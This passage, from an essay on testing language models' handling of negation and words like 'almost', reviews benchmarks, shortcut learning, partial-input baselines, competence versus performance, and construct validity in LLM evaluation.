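The smaller Llama model does barely better than the program that always gives the same answer. The 3-billion-parameter model does clearly better, but it answers all four versions correctly only 14.8 per cent of the time, far below the human 81.6 per cent.

In the last two columns, Llama 3.2 3B gets both the original and the paraphrase right in 62.5 per cent of cases, but both the original and the changed negation right in only 30.1 per cent. A model can produce such a gap by repeating its answer, because a paraphrase keeps the correct answer and changing the negation often changes it. BERT-large shows a similar gap although it is no better than always giving the most common answer. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that a model understood the passage but failed on the negation. A more informative figure would be the success rate on changed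 negations when the model gets both the original and the paraphrase right, with the paraphrase serving as a second check on the baseline.

In the extra training shown in the table, models predicted from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. It worked best with negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable" and "careless". Tan and Blanco conclude that the gains come specifically from learning about negation, because similar training on sentences without negation lowered most models' scores. But the training without negation raised RoBERTa-large's score from 54.1 to 63.9, a gain of about 10 points compared with 14 from the negation training, so most of this model's improvement may have little to do with negation. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 0.7 points from the negation training, which could be due to chance.

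CONDAQA has been public since 2022, so newer models may have trained on its passages and answers. The Llama models scored low, so they probably did not memorise much of it. A high score from a later model would be harder to interpret.

### The newest models

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and none ran the football reports on a large language model. Yoon and colleagues gave a few document questions to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but the other passage-based results come from GPT-4o and much smaller models. These results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, which may well interpret "almost" in a match report correctly.

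Some stronger models have been tested on edited questions that had no passages. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer their own versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31. Both scores have wide margins of error, and GPT-5.2's could easily be due to chance. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may have written a faulty question and then been right to reject the intended answer.

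On ordinary exams, the leading models make few reading errors, and they make the same ones consistently. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models took an official US law school admission test five times. They gave the same answer every time on 92 to 97 per cent of the 77 questions, and repeated their few mistakes in all five attempts. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the leading models answered consistently on 89 to 95 per cent, and small models on only 35 to 45 per cent.

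If the leading models are as consistent on reading tests, selecting items by a single correct baseline answer would introduce much less random error for them than for small models. Paired passages can also help explain errors that recur every time. The LSAT has no matched versions of its passages, so it can't show whether a model missed a particular word or misunderstood the whole text.

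## What can such a test establish about language understanding?

Schlegel and colleagues present their method as a way to evaluate "comprehension and language understanding", but it directly measures only whether models take words like "almost" into account. Showing that a model handles such words is different from showing that it comprehends a passage or understands language. To handle "almost", a model has to process it correctly wherever it affects the answer. Comprehending a passage requires grasping far more of the content than one word, and understanding language also depends on how the model arrives at its answers. Even the narrowest claim, that a model handles "almost", takes several steps to establish from a score.

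### From a low score to a failure on "almost"

Suppose a model gets the baseline and the control right but the intervention wrong. The argument for blaming the modification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model can handle the report and the question when there is no modification.
2. The intervention adds only the modification.
3. The added words change the answer for competent readers.
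4. Therefore, the model failed to process the modification.

A model that always names the first player can easily pass both the baseline and the control without being able to handle the report, but not every shortcut works so well. The BERT model given only a report's names and numbers got 29 per cent of the baselines right but only 1 per cent of the controls, so it passed both on at most 1 per cent of items.

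The claim that only the modification was added is doubtful for reports with several modifications. The control omits every modified sentence, which can be three of the six sentences. A model that can't compare distances might pick the right scorer in this shorter text because few players are left, and then pick the wrong one in the full report. But its wrong answers would be spread over several players, whereas 82 per cent of the actual errors repeated the baseline answer.

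Finally, competent readers may not agree that the answer changes. People got 87 per cent of the interventions right, so up to 13 per cent of the items might be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. That is small compared with the models' average failure rate of 81 per cent. The comparison is also fair in that it uses people's actual answers, which testers often neglect to do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation".

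Each premise can fail on particular items, but none of these counterexamples explains most of the low scores. The conclusion is only about one expression in one sentence, and a general claim about "almost" depends on how often such failures occur.

### What a high score leaves open

The matching argument, that a model with a high score processes the modification, assumes that only correct processing would make the model change its answer when the modification appears. That assumption is weak, because a shortcut can produce the same change. The retrained models with a DICE score of 94 almost never accepted a goal scored "from almost 25 metres", apparently because they had learned to skip sentences containing "almost".

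Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, a phrase unrelated to "negative predictive value" in medicine. A failure shows that a model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but a success can't confirm that it is right everywhere nearby, because nobody can write and label every possible small edit. They add that ordinary test sets, adversarial tests and challenge sets have the same limitation.

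*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) discusses how to check datasets. A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item, like the football models with hidden questions or reports. If it scores well, the dataset contains a shortcut. Researchers had often taken a low score to mean that a dataset was sound.

Feng and colleagues constructed a counterexample for natural language inference. They added one code letter to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that the two letters together determine the correct label:

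| Letter in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a single letter doesn't help predict the label. A partial-input baseline can't detect the pattern, but a model that receives both sentences can get every item right from the letters alone.

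Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI, a real inference dataset. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1 per cent of the time. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6 per cent, so it solved 15 per cent of the items the hypothesis alone had left unsolved. For instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when given the word "camera"; children in the similar training examples were smiling at cameras.

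Feng and colleagues argue that testers can't solve this by checking for every shortcut, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof, but it is still evidence. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to ignore "almost", skip every sentence containing it, or process it correctly. A DICE score of 98 practically rules out ignoring the word, so the probability of correct processing rises from a third to a half. If the model also accepts goals scored "from almost 26 metres", that rules out skipping too, and the main remaining doubt is whether the model uses a rule the tester hasn't thought of.

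The existence of a shortcut also does not prove that a model uses it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports experiments with contexts edited so that partial-input models must fail, and models with the full input largely succeed. The claim that the retrained football models skip sentences is credible because they failed a test designed to detect this, not merely because skipping sentences would have worked.

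### Failing with the ability intact

A high score can't prove that a model has an ability. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that it is also often a mistake to treat a low score as proof that the ability is absent. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

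Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, and adapting the task to each. In one case, an image classifier that had to choose from a fixed list of labels labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. Extractive models are similarly constrained, since they have to return a span even when the best answer would be "I'm not sure".

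In a paired test, correct answers on the baseline and control items already make many such obstacles unlikely. The remaining obstacles arise only with the modification. The models that complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird" may be an example, because researchers could get correct answers from them by switching off some of their components.

Retraining is harder to interpret in these terms. Firestone discusses image classifiers that labelled a cat as an elephant when it was given the texture of elephant skin. After training on images whose texture was no guide to the object, such networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape before, but their earlier task did not require it. This shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but the new training may have taught them this skill rather than revealed one they already had. The same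 doubt applies to the BERT model that reached a DICE score of 98 after training on football reports.

Some failures persist despite suitable training. Nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned related tasks, such as judging whether two objects were touching. Firestone considers this a deep difference between the networks and people, since limited eyesight and a lack of response options can't explain it. By this standard, the football models' failures were shallow, because ordinary training removed most of them, even if the models partly learned a shortcut instead.

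Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, make a similar argument about large language models in social science. They hold that a single success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity, while a single failure is not enough to deny one. A failure can have four causes:

- The task is beyond any language model.
- The task is beyond this particular model.
- The model could do the task, but training meant to make it helpful and harmless interferes.
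- The model could do the task, but the researcher's prompt doesn't bring the ability out.

They warn against blaming language models in general for failures caused by a poor prompt, and also against endlessly rewriting prompts for a model that can't do the task. The fine-tuned football models had no prompts or safety training that could interfere, and retraining removed most of the failures, so these particular models probably failed because they had not learned to use the modifications.

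Argyle and colleagues treat successes as the decisive evidence, and Gardner and colleagues treat failures that way. They don't contradict each other, because they are concerned with different claims:

| Claim | After one genuine success | After one genuine failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this under some conditions | Established | Still open |
| The model does this whenever it matters | Still open | Refuted |

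A success is genuine only if it didn't come from luck or a shortcut, and a failure is genuine only if the test item is sound. The claim that a model handles a phenomenon "wherever it affects the answer" is the stronger one, so genuine failures count against it even if the model has some hidden competence. Taken literally, this standard would also disqualify people, who sometimes misread, so in practice it is more useful to ask how often a model fails and under what conditions.

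### Does the test measure what its name implies?

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or personality, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the intended construct. A test can have a perfectly reliable score and still lack validity, as when a DICE score near 100 reflects the habit of skipping sentences.

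Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then coded each paper. Almost all had weaknesses in at least one area:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
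| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Concepts whose meaning is disputed accounted for 47.8 per cent of the definitions. This figure is approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52 on 46 papers).

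Bean and colleagues recommend measuring only the intended ability and separately testing any other skills the task requires, such as following a strict output format. The baselines and controls in the football test do this well. The test also has a human comparison and margins of error, which puts it ahead of most benchmarks in the review.

The test is weaker on coverage, which psychologists call content validity. Its six types of modification leave out several that Schlegel and colleagues mention, including negation by prefix or suffix ("unsuccessful") and adjectives that cancel the noun they describe ("fake"). All the questions are about events in football matches. A high score would therefore not support the claim that a model handles negation in general, even if every answer came from careful reading.

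### Which scores should agree?

A single score can't reveal whether a test measures one ability or several. Two recent proposals compare scores across many tests and models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from latent factor models, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply them to language models, the main hidden ability often turns out to be little more than the model's size. Kearns therefore adds size to the model explicitly. In simplified form, if y is a model's score on one test and fₖ is its level of ability k, then

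y = Σₖ λₖfₖ + e

fₖ = bₖ × log(size) + uₖ

Here λₖ is how much the test depends on ability k, e is measurement error, bₖ is how strongly the ability grows with size, and uₖ is the part of that ability that size doesn't explain. On public leaderboard results, this approach removed the dominant size factor. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than observational scaling laws, which also extract abilities from benchmark scores but don't account for measurement error.

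Under this proposal, researchers would have to give many models of known size several different negation tests, along with tests of other skills, and then check whether the negation scores still correlate with each other after controlling for size. The football results alone can't answer this, because average DICE scores followed size closely and twelve network configurations are far too few to separate the two. The size of commercial models is also often unknown.

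Kearns argues that having many benchmarks helps even if each one is flawed, because their errors average out. This holds when the errors are unrelated. If every negation test rewards skipping the negated sentence, the scores will agree closely because the tests share that flaw, and adding more tests of the same kind won't help.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes that researchers start from theory. They would first draw a nomological network, which is a map of how a construct should relate to specific tasks and to other constructs. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Researchers would then design a benchmark for each task in the network, check whether the scores are related as the network predicts, and revise the benchmarks or the network where they are not.

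Freiesleben's example is reasoning, but the steps also work for negation. The network might include explicit negation ("didn't score"), implicit negation ("was prevented from scoring") and adverbs such as "almost". As a convergent check, models with high DICE scores on football reports should, under this network, also do well on CONDAQA's negated Wikipedia passages. As a discriminant check, one might also predict that DICE scores are largely unrelated to how many football facts a model has memorised. A model that understands "almost" should do well both when the word cancels a goal and when it only changes the distance.

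The retrained models' results contradicted the last prediction. Such a mismatch doesn't show whether the test or the theory is wrong, but Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first, which would have been correct here.

A rival view, the causal account, holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists in the model and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers have mostly identified internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours, not broad abilities like reasoning. But negation is a fairly narrow behaviour. If researchers can find the components that make a model respond to "not" and show that switching them off changes its answers, they have causal evidence that correlations between scores can't provide. The causal account may therefore be more practical for negation than Freiesleben's example implies.

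### Defining comprehension before testing it

Even a valid test of negation would cover only a small part of reading. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) that researchers had been collecting difficult kinds of question without first deciding what a reader should get from a passage. They compare this to training as a sprinter by trying whatever gym exercises look hard. They think tests of particular linguistic phenomena are useful for analysing errors but should not be the main measure of comprehension.

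Their alternative is to define the content first. For stories, they propose four groups of questions, based on what psychologists have found that human readers keep track of:

- where people and things are, and where events happen
- what happens, and in what order
- how events and conditions cause other events
- how beliefs, desires and emotions lead people to act

In one example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain, barks and runs back in. A reader should know that Rover is now indoors, that it is still raining, and that Rover came in to avoid getting wet. The text doesn't state the last two facts, so an extractive test can't test for them properly. People rarely think to ask about such things because the answers seem obvious.

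Dunietz and colleagues tried this with 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a set of English exams. They asked for each piece of information in at least two ways and gave credit only if every answer about it was right.

| | Single questions | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| People | 96% | 93% |
| Chance | 15% | 4% |

XLNet had scored 81.75 per cent on RACE's own questions, so unfamiliar stories can't easily explain its low score. But the new questions differed in style, and their wrong options were deliberately written with words from the passage. The test used only two stories and one model, so the result is best seen as showing that a good exam score can hide large gaps in understanding.

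Dunietz and colleagues also consider XLNet brittle because its score fell by 17 points from single questions to groups, while people's fell by 3. Most of that difference follows from the different starting scores. If answers to two versions of a question were independent, a score of 37 per cent would fall by about 23 points, to 14 (0.37²), and a score of 96 per cent would fall by about 4, to 92. XLNet's drop is therefore no larger than expected from its low starting score.

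The broader argument goes further than this experiment supports. Schlegel and colleagues argue that processing modifications such as "almost" is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. Yet a reader who ignored "almost" could still have answered most of the questions in their dataset sample correctly. Whether such a reader comprehends well enough depends on the purpose. Someone who uses a model to find candidates for a medical trial needs it to distinguish an operation that a patient had from one the patient almost had. A definition of comprehension based on content would include this distinction under "what happens", along with many others that the football test doesn't cover.

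### Evidence from invented languages

A narrow test can support a positive claim about how a model works, though Dunietz and colleagues doubt that such tests can establish comprehension. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) use one to argue against the view that language models rely only on superficial patterns, such as which words usually occur together. They describe an invented language in plain English, without examples of its output, so that a correct answer goes against those patterns. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model and a Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off, running each rule 50 times.

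In one experiment, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Others included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. A model that only repeated what was in the prompt should have produced many rare pairs in both cases. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 57 per cent in the new-language stories and 0.2 per cent in the English ones. Llama showed no reliable difference.

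The translation tasks were harder. One combined about 17 rules for vocabulary, tense, word order and punctuation, and its correct answers used none of the characters in the prompt. Qwen with reasoning on had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is the most similar. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Across the translation tasks, Qwen sometimes matched the answer keys exactly.

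The exact matches are the best evidence. A model is very unlikely to satisfy so many unfamiliar rules by luck, and copying the prompt or continuing familiar phrases would produce different output. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text and found no sign that the models had learned the answers there. Occasional success is enough to show that a model can do something, so the many failures don't refute the claim. The researchers conclude that the models formed "meaning-mediated abstractions", by which they mean that the content of the instructions guided the output.

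The near matches are weaker evidence, because the main comparison was with random strings, and a model could beat those by getting a few symbols right. The view they refute is also extreme. Someone could accept that Qwen applied the rules and still deny that it understood the sentences, since replacing symbols according to instructions doesn't require knowing what a cat or a father is. Zimmerman and colleagues say their results are not evidence of understanding equivalent to a human's.

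The tasks also differ from reading about Naomi Daniel because the prompt explains what each invented ending means, whereas a reader of a football report must already know that "almost" negates a goal. A model that follows stated rules may therefore still fail to apply unstated ones when it reads. Conversely, a model that overlooks "almost" may still be capable of the abstraction that Zimmerman and colleagues describe.
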